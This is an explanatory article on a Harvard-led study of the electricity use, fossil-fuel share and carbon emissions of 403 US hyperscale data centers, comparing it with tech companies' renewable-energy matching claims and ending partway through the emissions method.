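# Fossil-fuel power and carbon emissions of US hyperscale data centers, and tech firms' renewable-energy claims

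## Why the same electricity can be called half fossil and fully renewable

Hyperscale data centers are very large facilities, typically drawing tens of megawatts, that run cloud services, train artificial intelligence models and serve those models to users. A Harvard-led study of 403 US hyperscale data centers, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, attributed about 54% of the electricity they used in a year to fossil fuels, mainly natural gas and coal. Several companies that run such facilities say they match all their electricity use with renewable energy.

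Google, Amazon and Microsoft each claim to "match" 100% of their electricity use with renewable energy, which is a weaker claim than running on it. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* reports a 100% match for the ninth year in a row, in a year when the company's electricity demand grew by 37%. Amazon claims the same for three consecutive years, and Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) claims it for the company's 2025 fiscal year. GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom* explains that Amazon bought as much clean energy as it used but still draws partly on fossil fuels.

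The 54% fossil and 100% renewable figures can both be arithmetically correct because they measure different things. The Harvard-led team calculated what the power plants around each facility burned, while the companies added up how much renewable power they had bought.

### What a hyperscale data center is

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store data and run websites, apps and AI systems. There is no official threshold for "hyperscale." *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), the June preprint of the Harvard-led study, uses three criteria. A big cloud or content company, or a landlord that leases space to such companies at scale, must run the facility. Its electrical capacity must be in the tens of megawatts. Its buildings must look, in satellite images and footprint data,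 like the large modular halls that these companies build. The study sets no minimum floor area because newer AI buildings can draw far more power per square meter than older cloud buildings.

The best-known operators are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but the companies that claim 100% renewable energy do not own all 403 facilities. Some belong to less familiar landlords, called colocation operators, whose buildings may house a tech company's computing.

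Hyperscale data centers use so much power because servers turn nearly all the electricity they consume into heat, and cooling systems need more electricity to remove it. Harvard Magazine's *Where Should Data Centers Go?* reports that hyperscale facilities draw three to five times as much power per square foot as traditional data centers, and that large sites draw as much as nearly 100,000 homes. Much of the computing that companies once ran in their own data centers has also moved to hyperscale facilities. Companies' internal data centers accounted for more than 60% of server electricity in 2014 but only about 10% in 2023, according to figures that Guidi and colleagues take from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

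A kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. The average facility in the June preprint had a capacity of about 40 megawatts. If it ran at full capacity all year, it would use about 350 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.35 TWh, but real facilities use much less.

Guidi and colleagues could not separate AI work from ordinary cloud computing inside a given building, so their totals also cover online shopping, social networks and file storage. They left out cryptocurrency mining.

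### Electricity from a common pool

A data center on the public grid draws electricity from a shared network fed by many power stations, so its power does not come from any particular plant. The physical properties of the lines determine where the current flows, and contracts have no effect on its path. A company may have signed a deal with a wind farm three states away, but its servers run on the same electricity as nearby homes and businesses.

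Grids store little energy relative to what flows through them, so generation has to equal consumption from moment to moment. In each region, a balancing authority ensures this by having power plants produce more when demand rises and less when it falls. The most important one here is PJM, which covers the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest and serves most of Virginia's data centers. Virginia has 142 of the 403 facilities, more than any other state.

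In the June preprint, about 60% of the electricity attributed to data centers in PJM came from fossil fuels, 33% from nuclear plants and 7% from renewables. A data center in northern Virginia draws on roughly that mix, whatever power contracts its owner has signed. The match is approximate because power flows between regions and the mix changes over the day. An annual regional average is a convention for assigning shares of a supply that nobody can physically divide.

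### From fuel to carbon dioxide

The share of fossil fuel in the mix does not by itself determine emissions. A coal plant emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as a modern gas plant, so two regions with the same fossil share can have very different footprints. Carbon intensity, the CO2 emitted per unit of electricity, usually in grams per kilowatt-hour, accounts for this difference. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026), an account of the published study by one of its authors, reports that electricity in Wyoming had more than twice the carbon intensity of electricity in Oregon.

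Multiplying a facility's electricity use by the average carbon intensity of its region's electricity gives its share of the region's emissions. A hypothetical facility that uses 200 million kilowatt-hours a year in a region averaging 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour has a share of 80,000 metric tons of CO2 a year.

Companies sort their emissions into scopes. Scope 1 covers the fuel a company burns itself, such as in backup generators or delivery vans. Scope 2 covers the emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers most of the rest, such as the manufacture of the servers and the concrete in the buildings. For a cloud company, Scope 2 can be much larger than Scope 1. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026) lists about 118,000 metric tons under Scope 1 for fiscal 2020, and about 4.3 million under Scope 2 based on the emissions of the local grid.

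The whole dispute is about Scope 2 emissions, which come from power plants that someone else owns. Each plant serves millions of customers, so companies need a rule for dividing its emissions among them, and they use two.

### Two rules for dividing the pool

Location-based accounting calculates the emissions of purchased electricity from the average mix of the local grid. Two neighbors who use the same amount of power are assigned the same emissions, even if one has bought a lot of wind energy and the other none.

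Market-based accounting calculates a buyer's emissions from the contracts and certificates it holds. Each certificate is a tradable record that a plant generated one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. A buyer with enough certificates can report zero emissions for its power, even where the plants around it burn mostly gas.

Suppose fossil plants generate 60% of the electricity in the invented facility's region, and its owner buys certificates for 200 million kilowatt-hours from wind farms elsewhere. Under the location-based rule, the facility's electricity is 60% fossil and it is responsible for 80,000 metric tons of emissions, while under the market-based rule its electricity is 100% renewable and it is responsible for none. Both calculations are correct under their own rules, and the difference between them does not reflect any change in how power plants ran.

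Under the location-based method, the wind farms' output counts toward their region's average mix, so every local customer gets a share of it. The certificate holder claims all of the same output under the market-based method. Each method can be consistent on its own, but a reader who combines one company's location-based figure with another's market-based figure will count the same wind power twice.

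The Harvard-led study uses a location-based method, which assigns each facility the mix of power plants in its regional grid. Dominici writes that the team deliberately did not rely on companies' sustainability reports. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* similarly uses regional electricity mixes for about 6,700 data centers worldwide. Its foreword is polemical (it accuses Amazon's cloud business of "unscrupulous profit interests"), but the method is standard and doesn't depend on the rhetoric.

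The companies base their 100% renewable claims on the electricity they procure. Alphabet, Google's parent company, divides the megawatt-hours of renewable electricity it procured during the year by the megawatt-hours its operations consumed worldwide. The most important question is what counts as "procured", but the calculation also doesn't require the purchase and the consumption to occur in the same hour or on the same grid.

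Google also publishes figures for individual sites. Its data center in Mesa, Arizona runs on 86% clean electricity, according to a company disclosure reported in Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). This is consistent with the 100% figure, which compares the whole company's renewable energy purchases over a year with its electricity use over that year.

The 54% fossil and 100% renewable figures aren't comparable enough for the difference between them to show how much anyone exaggerated. The non-fossil share includes nuclear power as well as renewables. In the June preprint, which has the same fossil share as the published paper, about 21% of the electricity came from nuclear plants and only about 25% from renewables. The location-based counterpart to "100% renewable" is therefore about 25%, a starker contrast than the 54% fossil figure suggests. However, the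 54% combines US facilities with many different operators, while each corporate figure covers one company's operations worldwide, including its offices and (for Amazon) its warehouses. The national average therefore can't be used to work out any one company's fossil share.

### What a new data center or a new purchase changes

Both rules divide up emissions that have already occurred, so neither measures how total emissions change when a company opens another data center or signs another clean-energy contract.

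When a new data center switches on, the balancing authority needs extra output. This often comes from a gas plant, because a nuclear plant already running at full power can't supply more, and neither can a wind farm on a still day. Guidi and colleagues point out that the plants that respond to new demand generally have different emission rates from the average of all plants. They say decisions about where or when to run a new data center should use methods that track this response, and they leave that work to future research.

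Purchases raise the same difficulty. A contract that gets a new wind farm built can lower emissions, while a certificate from a wind farm that would have run anyway may not change them at all, yet market-based accounting treats the two the same. The actual change in emissions matters most for the climate. It may be larger or smaller than the location-based figure, and a market-based figure of zero does not show that it is zero.

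### The Harvard-led study

"Assessing the carbon emissions and energy consumption of US hyperscale data centres" (Guidi et al., *Nature Sustainability*, 16 November 2026) estimates in its central scenario that 403 facilities used about 82 TWh, or 1.8% of US electricity, from May 2024 to April 2025. The range is 68 to 99 TWh because the researchers could not observe how hard each building was running. Harvard's press release, *Hyperscale data centers' energy consumption, carbon emissions newly estimated by researchers* (Brownstein, 2026), describes the study as one of the first facility-by-facility estimates. Gas supplied about 38% of the power and coal about 15%. The study attributes 25.7 million metric tons of CO2 to the facilities, with a range of 21 to 31 million. The last peer-reviewed estimate, from 2018 data, was 10.5 million. Francesca Dominici, a biostatistician at the Harvard T.H.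 Chan School of Public Health and corresponding author of the June preprint, compares the 25.7 million figure to Denmark's emissions.

Dividing the central emissions figure by the central electricity figure gives a carbon intensity of about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour. Earlier versions of the paper, from February and June 2026, are still in circulation. The June preprint has the same electricity use and fossil share as the published article, but the November figures replace its estimates of 37 to 54 million metric tons of emissions and a carbon intensity of about 545 grams per kilowatt-hour.

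They also describe a period that ended in April 2025. Guidi said that companies had since built new facilities and expanded existing ones, and that both the electricity use and the carbon footprint could already be substantially larger (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*).

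## How the study found 403 facilities and estimated their electricity use

Governments in the United States do not track data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the power sector, and neither operators nor utilities have to publish a site's consumption, according to a Wired article excerpted in Slashdot's *Just 400 US Data Centers Use More Electricity Than Michigan* (2026). Operators often treat the figure as a trade secret. There is no authoritative public list of hyperscale facilities, as Dominici found when the project began. The Harvard-led team therefore had to find the facilities first, then estimate each one's electricity use without meter readings.

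The June preprint describes the method in the most detail, and its electricity totals are the same as those in the November article.

### From 675 records to 403 buildings

Guidi and colleagues started with 675 records of US hyperscale data centers from Baxtel, a company that compiles data on the industry. Each record included the operator's name, an address and coordinates. Baxtel also had power capacities for 397 facilities and floor areas for 392. Its researchers gather this information from news reports, satellite images, direct contact with operators and audits of some facilities.

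The team then checked that each record matched a real hyperscale data center. They converted each address to a point on the rooftop or at the center of the land parcel, and searched for a building outline around that point in OpenStreetMap, a free, volunteer-edited map with outlines for more than 64 million US buildings. Next they examined high-resolution aerial images for the usual signs of a hyperscale campus, such as large uniform halls, several similar buildings side by side, and visible electrical equipment.

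The researchers obtained a floor area for 403 facilities and dropped the other 272. A dropped site could still be a working data center. The map may have had no rooftop point for its address, the address may have led to a different building on the same campus, or the site may have been too new to appear in the images.

The missing sites could matter a lot, because their sizes are unknown. Baxtel had capacity figures for 397 of the 675 records, and 397 of the 403 retained facilities have one, so the 272 missing sites apparently had none. Guidi and colleagues argue that leaving out smaller facilities has little effect on the totals, since the largest sites use a disproportionate share of the power. That is true, but the preprint has no evidence that the missing sites are small. If many of them are new, they could well be larger than average.

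### What "capacity" measures

In this study, a facility's capacity is the most power its electrical equipment can deliver to the whole site, including cooling. The median capacity in the June preprint is 36 megawatts, a little below the average.

Six of the 403 facilities had a floor area but no reported capacity. The team estimated their capacity from floor area, climate and balancing authority, using a gradient-boosted regression tree. This statistical model adds together many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. In repeated tests on randomly held-back facilities, it explained only about half of the variation in capacity, and it did worse when the team held back a whole climate category.

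This affects only six facilities. When Guidi and colleagues removed them, the central total fell by about 1%, from 81.8 to 81.0 TWh.

Baxtel's own figures for the other 397 facilities matter far more. An aerial image can show a building's location and size, but not how many megawatts its electrical equipment can deliver. The team did check whether the capacities were plausible for the buildings' size, and found an average of about 1,600 watts per square meter of floor, close to the 1,743 cited from a Goldman Sachs report. This check would catch a dataset that was wrong by a factor of three, but probably not by 15%.

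### The formula and its four coefficients

The calculation for each facility is a single multiplication:

annual electricity (MWh) = capacity (MW) × 8,760 hours × facility-load coefficient

A year has 8,760 hours. The facility-load coefficient is the fraction of its capacity that a facility is assumed to draw, on average, over the year. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the facility ran at full capacity all year.

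The 403 facilities have a combined capacity of roughly 16,100 megawatts and would use about 141 TWh a year at full power. The study's total is that figure multiplied by a coefficient, the assumed share of full-power use. Guidi and colleagues calculated the total with four different coefficients. The last column shows the result of each for a facility with the median capacity of 36 megawatts.

| Coefficient | Situation it represents | Total for 403 facilities (TWh) | A 36 MW facility (GWh) |
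|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Conventional servers, building sized for their rated maximum power | 67.7 | 151 |
| 0.58 (central) | Conventional servers, building sized for their measured maximum power | 81.8 | 183 |
| 0.663 | Average load of a server, applied to the whole building | 93.5 | 209 |
| 0.70 | Heavy use for AI training | 98.6 | 221 |

The value 0.663 comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's parameters for hyperscale servers. Under these parameters, a server runs at full power for 48.8% of the hours in a year and idles for the other 51.2%, drawing 34.2% of full power while idle. Its average draw is therefore 0.488 + (0.512 × 0.342) = 0.663 of its maximum.

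But 0.663 is the average for a server, and the capacity figures are for buildings. Engineers size a building's electrical equipment for the worst cooling conditions, add a safety margin and leave room for more servers, so a building uses a smaller fraction of its capacity, on average, than a server does. Guidi and colleagues kept 0.663 to make their results comparable with earlier estimates, but they think it probably overstates consumption.

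The values 0.48 and 0.58 come from Newkirk and colleagues, who built an open-source tool for modeling how power flows through a data center. Both are for conventional servers, but they assume different amounts of spare capacity in the building. Manufacturers rate servers for more power than they draw even at full load. A building sized for the rated power therefore has a lot of capacity it never uses, and on average it draws about 48% of its total capacity, compared with about 58% for a building sized for the servers' measured maximum.

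Newkirk's model gives higher values for facilities that train AI models, about 62% if the building is sized for rated power and 75% if it is sized for measured power. The Harvard-led team chose 70% to represent a group of facilities that does a lot of AI training.

### Why 0.58 became the central value

Guidi and colleagues say they chose 0.58 because it matches Newkirk's result for conventional servers in a building sized for measured power and agrees with their own separate calculation.

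That calculation starts with the servers' average draw, which the team put at 59% of rated power. This is lower than 66.3% because it assumes a busy server draws 85% of its rated maximum. The team then multiplied by power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a facility's total electricity use to the electricity its computing equipment uses. A ratio of 1.32 means cooling and other overhead add 32%. Finally, they divided by 1.30 to account for the building's spare capacity. For PJM, the mid-Atlantic balancing authority, this gives 0.59 × 1.32 ÷ 1.30, or about 0.60.

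They repeated this for the eight balancing authorities where data centers use the most electricity, which together account for more than 80% of the total. The results ranged from 0.54 in mild coastal climates to 0.64 in Texas, with a weighted average of 0.59.

This check provides weaker support than the preprint suggests by calling it independent. Both the check and Newkirk's model use server parameters from Lawrence Berkeley, so an error in those would affect both. The divisor of 1.30 is also only illustrative, as Guidi and colleagues acknowledge. With a divisor of 1.20, the weighted average would have been 0.64 and the national total about 90 TWh. So 0.58 is a reasonable middle value, and Guidi and colleagues are right not to present it as a measurement.

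The range of 68 to 99 TWh covers only the uncertainty about the coefficient. It leaves out any errors in Baxtel's capacities and the electricity used by the missing facilities. It also isn't a confidence interval, because nobody has estimated the probability that the true figure lies inside it.

### One facility, worked through

A facility with the median capacity of 36 megawatts would use 36 × 8,760 = 315,360 megawatt-hours if it ran at full power all year. Multiplying by 0.58 gives about 183,000 megawatt-hours, or 183 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a million kilowatt-hours).

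The supplement to the June preprint gives a different median, 209 GWh. The formula produces that number with a coefficient of 0.663, so it is probably left over from an earlier version of the analysis. The supplement also puts the middle half of facilities between 128 and 290 GWh. If that range was calculated with the same coefficient, it would be about 112 to 254 GWh at the central coefficient.

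The estimate for any one building is much less reliable than the national total. The share of capacity that a facility actually draws varies from site to site, and a half-empty building could draw far less than 48%. Some of these errors cancel out across the 403 facilities, because some buildings run above the assumed average and others below it. An error in the assumed average doesn't cancel out. If the typical facility draws 50% of its capacity, the central total is too high by about 11 TWh.

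### Does the total fit with other estimates?

The last peer-reviewed estimate of electricity use by US hyperscale data centers, from Siddik and colleagues, was 22.85 TWh in 2018. The new central figure is about 3.6 times as high. In National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers Use as Much Electricity as an Entire State* (2026), Dominici described consumption as at least three times higher. That holds for roughly the whole range, since the low end, 68 TWh, is almost exactly three times the 2018 figure.

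The increase is too large to come only from a difference in method, but its exact ratio is less certain. Siddik and colleagues estimated electricity use from floor space and used a different list of buildings. Hyperscale facilities have also taken over work from smaller, less efficient data centers, so some of the 59 extra terawatt-hours comes from computing that moved rather than from new demand on the grid.

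Guidi and colleagues also cite a more recent estimate from the International Energy Agency (IEA) that all US data centers used about 200 TWh in 2024, and that hyperscale sites used roughly 60% of that, or 120 TWh. By this estimate, the 403 facilities would account for 68% of US hyperscale electricity use in the central scenario, and between 56% and 82% across all four scenarios.

As a rough check, if the 272 dropped sites were as large on average as the 403 that remained, all 675 would use about 137 TWh in the central scenario, somewhat more than the IEA's implied figure. The difference could mean that the missing sites were slightly smaller than average or that some were not yet running. The rough agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show which coefficient is right, because both the size of the missing sites and the IEA's figure are uncertain. Scientific American's coverage of the IEA's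 report also notes that data centers collect and report only limited data on their energy use.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory instead bases its national estimates on the number of servers installed across the country, modeling how much power they draw and adding the electricity used for cooling. This method covers every kind of data center but doesn't assign the electricity to particular buildings. Climate Adaptation Platform's *Hyperscale Data Centres* reports the laboratory's projection that data centers could account for up to 12% of US electricity by 2028. The Harvard-led study's 1.8% is much lower mainly because it covers 403 facilities in 2024 and 2025, while the laboratory's figure is the high end of a forecast for the whole industry. The IEA estimates that all US data centers together already used more than 4% of the country's electricity in 2024.

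### The Michigan comparison

Much of the news coverage compared the facilities' electricity use with Michigan's, and several outlets got the comparison wrong. Michigan, Indiana and Tennessee each use roughly 100 TWh a year. The central estimate for the facilities, 82 TWh, is about four-fifths of that. Only the highest of the four scenarios, 98.6 TWh, comes close to Michigan's use, and none clearly exceeds it.

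Downing (2026), in *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity*, correctly puts the facilities' use at "more than 80%" of Michigan's consumption. The unit in the headline should be terawatt-hours, because a terawatt is a rate of use, and the facilities' average rate was about 0.009 terawatts. Udinmwen (2026), in *So much for green AI*, says the facilities use more electricity than Michigan, which is also the claim in Slashdot's headline. Shah (2026), in *Over 400 American AI Data Centers Use As Much Electricity As Wisconsin*, says Michigan and Indiana each use as much as the facilities too.

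The researchers are partly responsible for this. In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues call the data centers' total consumption "comparable" to that of Indiana, Michigan and Tennessee without specifying a scenario. Dominici is more careful about the published study, and writes that the upper estimate "approaches" the consumption of those states. Comparisons with some countries are better supported. The central figure is higher than the 2024 consumption of Denmark, Finland, Nigeria or Venezuela, according to Worldometer statistics that Edwards cites.

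For people who run power grids, the distribution within the country matters more than these comparisons. Virginia's 142 facilities used about 21 TWh in the central scenario, a quarter of the total. Oregon's 56 used 11 TWh, Ohio's 38 used 9 TWh and Iowa's 26 used 7 TWh. Electricity use per facility also differed a lot between states. It was nearly twice as high in Iowa as in Virginia, and three times as high in Nebraska, which had eight facilities. The national share of hyperscale facilities is 1.8%, but *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that they take 10% or more of all the electricity sold in at least four states.

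### Can anyone check the estimate?

The February draft of *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the same 403 facilities used "at least 2.10%" of US electricity, close to the share that a coefficient of 0.663 produces. By June, the researchers had lowered the central figure to 1.8% and stopped calling it a minimum. They explained that the missing facilities make the total too low, but the coefficient could make it too low or too high, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain. The revision was an improvement, and it withdrew the earlier claim of "at least 2.10%".

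Outsiders can check only part of the work. Dominici writes that the code is public, "so anyone can check our work," but the team's agreement with its data supplier prohibits publishing the list of facilities. Guidi and colleagues instead released artificial data with similar statistical properties, along with totals for each state and balancing authority. They also offer to share the original dataset with researchers who collaborate with them.

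With these materials, another researcher can confirm that the code runs and the arithmetic is right. But the most likely errors are in the inputs, such as a wrong capacity for a large campus or a building that isn't a hyperscale data center. Finding these errors would require the real list of facilities. Metered consumption from even a few dozen sites would be more useful, because it would test the coefficient directly.

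### How much of the electricity is for AI?

Some of the facilities do no AI work, according to the Wired article that Slashdot excerpts, although Shah's headline calls them all "AI data centers." Operators don't disclose how much of a building's computing is for AI.

Guidi and colleagues reply that relatively few facilities appeared to specialize in AI during the study period, so their different behavior should have a limited effect on the totals. But a small number of very large sites could still use a lot of electricity, and according to an industry report they cite, AI is the main purpose of new construction.

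AI facilities' unknown share of capacity also affects the total, because facilities that train AI models probably draw a larger fraction of their capacity. If conventional facilities ran at 0.58 of capacity and AI facilities at 0.70, every 10% of the combined capacity that belonged to AI facilities would add about 1.7 TWh to the central estimate. If AI facilities made up half of the capacity, the total would be about 90 TWh.

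The 82 TWh also leaves out any AI work in the 272 missing facilities and in smaller data centers, so it can't be used as an estimate of AI's electricity use in the United States. For AI alone, Guidi and colleagues refer readers to a study by Xiao and colleagues, who modeled AI servers from the supply of hardware and did not try to identify the buildings that house them.

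## How grid power was assigned to each facility, and what the 54% means

Guidi and colleagues estimated each facility's electricity use, then assigned the facility the average fuel mix of its regional grid. The 54% fossil share therefore depends on where the facilities are and does not account for their owners' power purchases.

### The attribution rule

The team used boundary maps from WattTime, a nonprofit that tracks power-sector emissions, to place the 403 facilities and the power plants in balancing authorities. They took the plants' output from the 2023 edition of eGRID, the US Environmental Protection Agency's database of power-plant generation and emissions, which had 4,819 usable plant records.

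The rule assumes that every plant in a balancing authority supplies every data center there, in proportion to the plant's generation over the year:

plant's share = plant's annual generation ÷ annual generation of all plants in the balancing authority

electricity assigned to the plant (MWh) = facility's annual use (MWh) × plant's share

The shares in each balancing authority add up to 1, so the rule counts all of a facility's electricity exactly once. Here is how it would work in a hypothetical region with three plants and a data center that uses 200,000 megawatt-hours a year.

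| Plant | Annual generation (MWh) | Share | Electricity assigned (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 6,000,000 | 0.60 | 120,000 |
| Nuclear | 3,000,000 | 0.30 | 60,000 |
| Wind | 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 20,000 |

Under this rule, the data center's electricity is 60% fossil, as it would be for a school or a steel mill in the same region.

Guidi and colleagues write that they "pinpointed" the plants that supply each data center, but that word is too strong because their method is an accounting convention. They also call the data centers' load "additional" demand in their supplement, but their formula treats a new data center the same as a factory that has been on the grid for 50 years.

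The team calculated the national figure by averaging the regional mixes, weighting each by its region's data center electricity use. The facility-load coefficient scales every facility by the same factor, so it cancels out of this average and the fossil share is about 54% in all four scenarios.

### The mix, and PJM's part in it

The June preprint gives the fuel shares to one decimal place, as in the table below. Its renewables category includes hydropower and biomass, and oil and other fossil fuels make up about half a percentage point.

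The published paper has the same mix, according to the rounded figures in Dominici's account and National Geographic's report.

PJM affects the result far more than any other region. Its data centers used 37.5 of the 81.8 TWh in the preprint's central scenario, or 46%. Subtracting PJM's electricity from the national totals leaves a very different mix for the other regions combined.

| Source | All 403 facilities | In PJM | Outside PJM (calculated) |
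|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 53.9% | 60.0% | 49% |
| of which gas | 38.2% | 45.5% | 32% |
| of which coal | 15.2% | 13.8% | 16% |
| Nuclear | 20.9% | 33.1% | 11% |
| Renewables | 25.3% | 6.8% | 41% |

Few data centers have a renewable share near the overall 25%. A data center in PJM gets about 7% of its power from renewables under this rule, while the average elsewhere is about 41%, helped by hydropower in the Pacific Northwest and wind in the Plains. The fossil share varies less, partly because PJM's many nuclear plants supply some of the non-fossil power that dams and wind farms supply elsewhere. The Tennessee Valley Authority's region also relies heavily on nuclear power, with a mix of 47.6% fossil and 41.7% nuclear.

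The February draft by Guidi and colleagues put the fossil share at "almost 60%" for the same 403 facilities, about 5 points above the June figure of 53.9%. The lower coefficient adopted in June can't explain the drop, since it cancels out when the share is calculated. The drop must come mainly from the power-plant data or how the team processed them. By June the team had moved to the 2023 edition of eGRID, which came out after they first submitted the paper. A change this large for the same facilities is a good reason not to take the decimal in 53.9% seriously.

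### Are data centers more fossil-powered than everyone else?

The data centers don't appear to rely more on fossil fuels than the country as a whole. The study puts their fossil share at 54%, while the US Energy Information Administration puts fossil fuels at about 60% of the country's utility-scale generation in 2023, with gas at 43% and coal at 16%. Nuclear supplied about 19% and renewables about 21%. The national fossil share was a little lower in 2024 and 2025, but still above 54%. The fairest comparison is with 2023, because the study's plant data are from that year.

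The 54% describes the grids the facilities are on. Taken at face value, it puts data centers slightly below the national average for fossil-fuel share, so it does not show that they depend more on fossil fuels than other electricity users do. But the study is weak evidence that data centers are cleaner than average, because the gap is only about 6 points and would nearly close with the February draft's numbers.

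Dominici's account of the published paper is consistent with this. She writes that about a quarter of the facilities' demand was in regions with a higher carbon intensity than the national average. The figure in the June preprint was 90%. PJM alone accounts for far more than a quarter of the demand, so its carbon intensity can no longer be above average in the published version. That is plausible, because PJM has roughly the same fossil share as the country as a whole, with somewhat less coal and much more nuclear power.

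Some of the coverage makes the 54% sound like a finding specifically about data centers. Harvard's press release, by Brownstein, describes the facilities as "powered mostly by fossil fuels", which is true under the study's rule but would be equally true of the average American home. National Geographic's subheading says *most* hyperscale data centers run on fossil fuels, but the study assigns each facility a blend of sources and doesn't sort them into fossil and non-fossil. The summary of Udinmwen's article says coal supplies "15% of the surge", but 15% is coal's share of the average mix. Coal's share could be very different among the plants that ramp up to meet growing demand.

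### Where the rule could go wrong

The rule ignores the power that balancing authorities constantly trade with each other. Exports cause little error, because the rule assumes the power that leaves has the same mix as the power that stays, but imports matter more. If a region's own plants are 50% fossil and it imports a tenth of its power from a neighbor whose mix is 80% fossil, its customers' real mix is 53% fossil. In the Pacific Northwest, where two balancing authorities (PacifiCorp West and the Bonneville Power Administration) serve about 15% of the data centers' demand, imported hydropower would make the study's fossil share too high and imported coal power would make it too low.

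PJM has the opposite problem, because it's so big that one average hides a lot of regional variation. The June preprint assigns data centers in Virginia, Ohio and Illinois the same carbon intensity, though Illinois has far more nuclear power than Ohio. When the transmission lines between parts of PJM are full, nearby plants have to supply more of the local demand. A data center outside Chicago therefore probably uses less fossil power than the rule assigns it, and one in Ohio probably uses more. These errors would partly cancel if the facilities were spread evenly, but the facilities cluster in northern Virginia, and it isn't obvious whether power there is more or less fossil-heavy than the PJM average. If the average is wrong by 5 percentage points for PJM's data centers, the national figure is wrong by about 2.3 points.

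Annual averages also don't account for when a facility uses power. Data centers run day and night, while most other demand peaks in the daytime or evening. In a hypothetical region, nuclear plants always produce 40 units of power and gas covers the rest. Total demand is 100 units by day and 60 at night, so gas supplies half of the region's power over the whole day. A data center with constant demand would get 60% of its power from gas by day and 33% at night, an average of about 47%. On a grid like this, which resembles PJM in having a lot of nuclear power, the annual average slightly overstates a steady user's fossil share. On a grid with a lot of solar power, it can understate that share, because a steady user takes more of its electricity after dark than other customers do.

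Cooling complicates this because data centers need more power in hot weather. Guidi and colleagues say the effect could raise or lower emissions depending on the region, and that measuring it would require hourly data on both facilities and grids.

The mismatch in dates probably matters less. The facilities' electricity use is for May 2024 to April 2025, but the plant data are for 2023, because the Environmental Protection Agency publishes complete plant records only after a delay. The national fossil share fell slightly after 2023, so the older data probably make the 54% a little too high. Using 2022 plant data instead of 2023 data changed the preprint's emissions total by about 3%, which gives a rough idea of how much the choice of year matters.

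Guidi and colleagues left out generating units smaller than 25 megawatts because the database lacks the plant-level figures they needed, and rooftop solar is largely absent too. These gaps make the fossil share too high, especially in regions with a lot of small solar installations. The team argues that the national effect is limited, since small-scale solar produced about 85 TWh in 2024, or 2% of US generation. Adding that much solar power evenly to every region would lower the 54% to about 53%. The data may also omit gas turbines that data centers run on their own sites, and including those would raise the figure.

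### Would the missing facilities change the mix?

The 272 sites that the team dropped could also change the mix if they are on different grids from the remaining sites. Some evidence suggests that many are in Virginia. *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon's electricity use* (2026), an analysis by the environmental news outlet Grist republished in Fortune, compares the study's estimates with each state's electricity sales. The study's 142 Virginia facilities use electricity equal to about 15% of the state's sales. But Dominion Energy, the largest seller of electricity in Virginia, estimates that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025.

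These percentages aren't directly comparable, because Dominion's covers data centers of every size, a later year and only its own customers. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the study misses much of Virginia's data center demand and so gives PJM too little weight.

The effect on the fuel mix is small, though. Adding 20 TWh in PJM, which would nearly double Virginia's total, raises the national fossil share only from 54% to 55%. Including the Oregon sites missing from the study would probably lower it. The study's facilities in Oregon used the equivalent of 18.6% of the state's 2024 electricity sales. An analysis for the state by the consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia put all data centers at about 23% of Oregon's electricity use in 2025.

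In an earlier paper, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), the same group, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, applied a similar approach to 2,132 US data centers of all kinds. They found that 56% of the electricity these centers used in the year to August 2024 came from fossil fuels. This isn't independent evidence, but it suggests that the share doesn't depend much on which data centers are in the sample. It seems safe to say that fossil fuels make up somewhat more than half of the average grid mix where data centers operate.

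### Why the study leaves out purchase contracts

Guidi and colleagues exclude power purchase agreements, the long-term contracts under which companies buy the output of wind and solar farms. They say the results should reflect the physical supply on each grid "rather than contractual claims". They would count a contract only if someone could independently verify that the generation matched the data center's consumption one-to-one at the time the power was used.

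In the invented region above, the data center would still be assigned a mix of 60% gas and 10% wind if its owner contracted with the local wind farm for all 200,000 megawatt-hours. If the contract had paid for the wind farm to be built, the regional average would be slightly cleaner for every customer, including the data center.

This is sensible for a study of the fuels burned to supply grid power, and it avoids counting the wind farm's output twice. Including contracts would also have required knowing which ones belonged to which buildings and when each wind or solar farm was generating.

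With this method, the study can't distinguish a company that paid for a new wind farm next to its data center from one that bought nothing. The June preprint says that 90% of the demand was on dirtier-than-average grids "despite the fact that" some of the largest operators are also among the largest private buyers of renewable energy. The published version replaced the 90% figure, but the contrast would be flawed with any figure. A company's purchases can affect its result only by changing the average for a whole region, so a high fossil share is no evidence that the purchases failed.

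## How the emissions figure was calculated, and why it fell before publication

The published estimate is 25.7 million metric tons of CO2 a year. The June preprint, released five months earlier, gave 44.6 million for the same buildings, electricity use and fossil share. The lower figure is much more plausible. The June figure was probably calculated with the wrong kind of emission rate, one that leaves out nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power.

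### From electricity to carbon dioxide

The team had already divided each facility's electricity among the power plants in its region. For each plant, eGRID gives an emission rate, the CO2 released per unit of electricity over a year. Guidi and colleagues multiply the two:

emissions from a plant (metric tons) = electricity assigned to the plant (MWh) × plant's emission rate (metric tons per MWh)

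They then add up the emissions from all the plants and divide by all the electricity:

carbon intensity = total emissions ÷ total electricity

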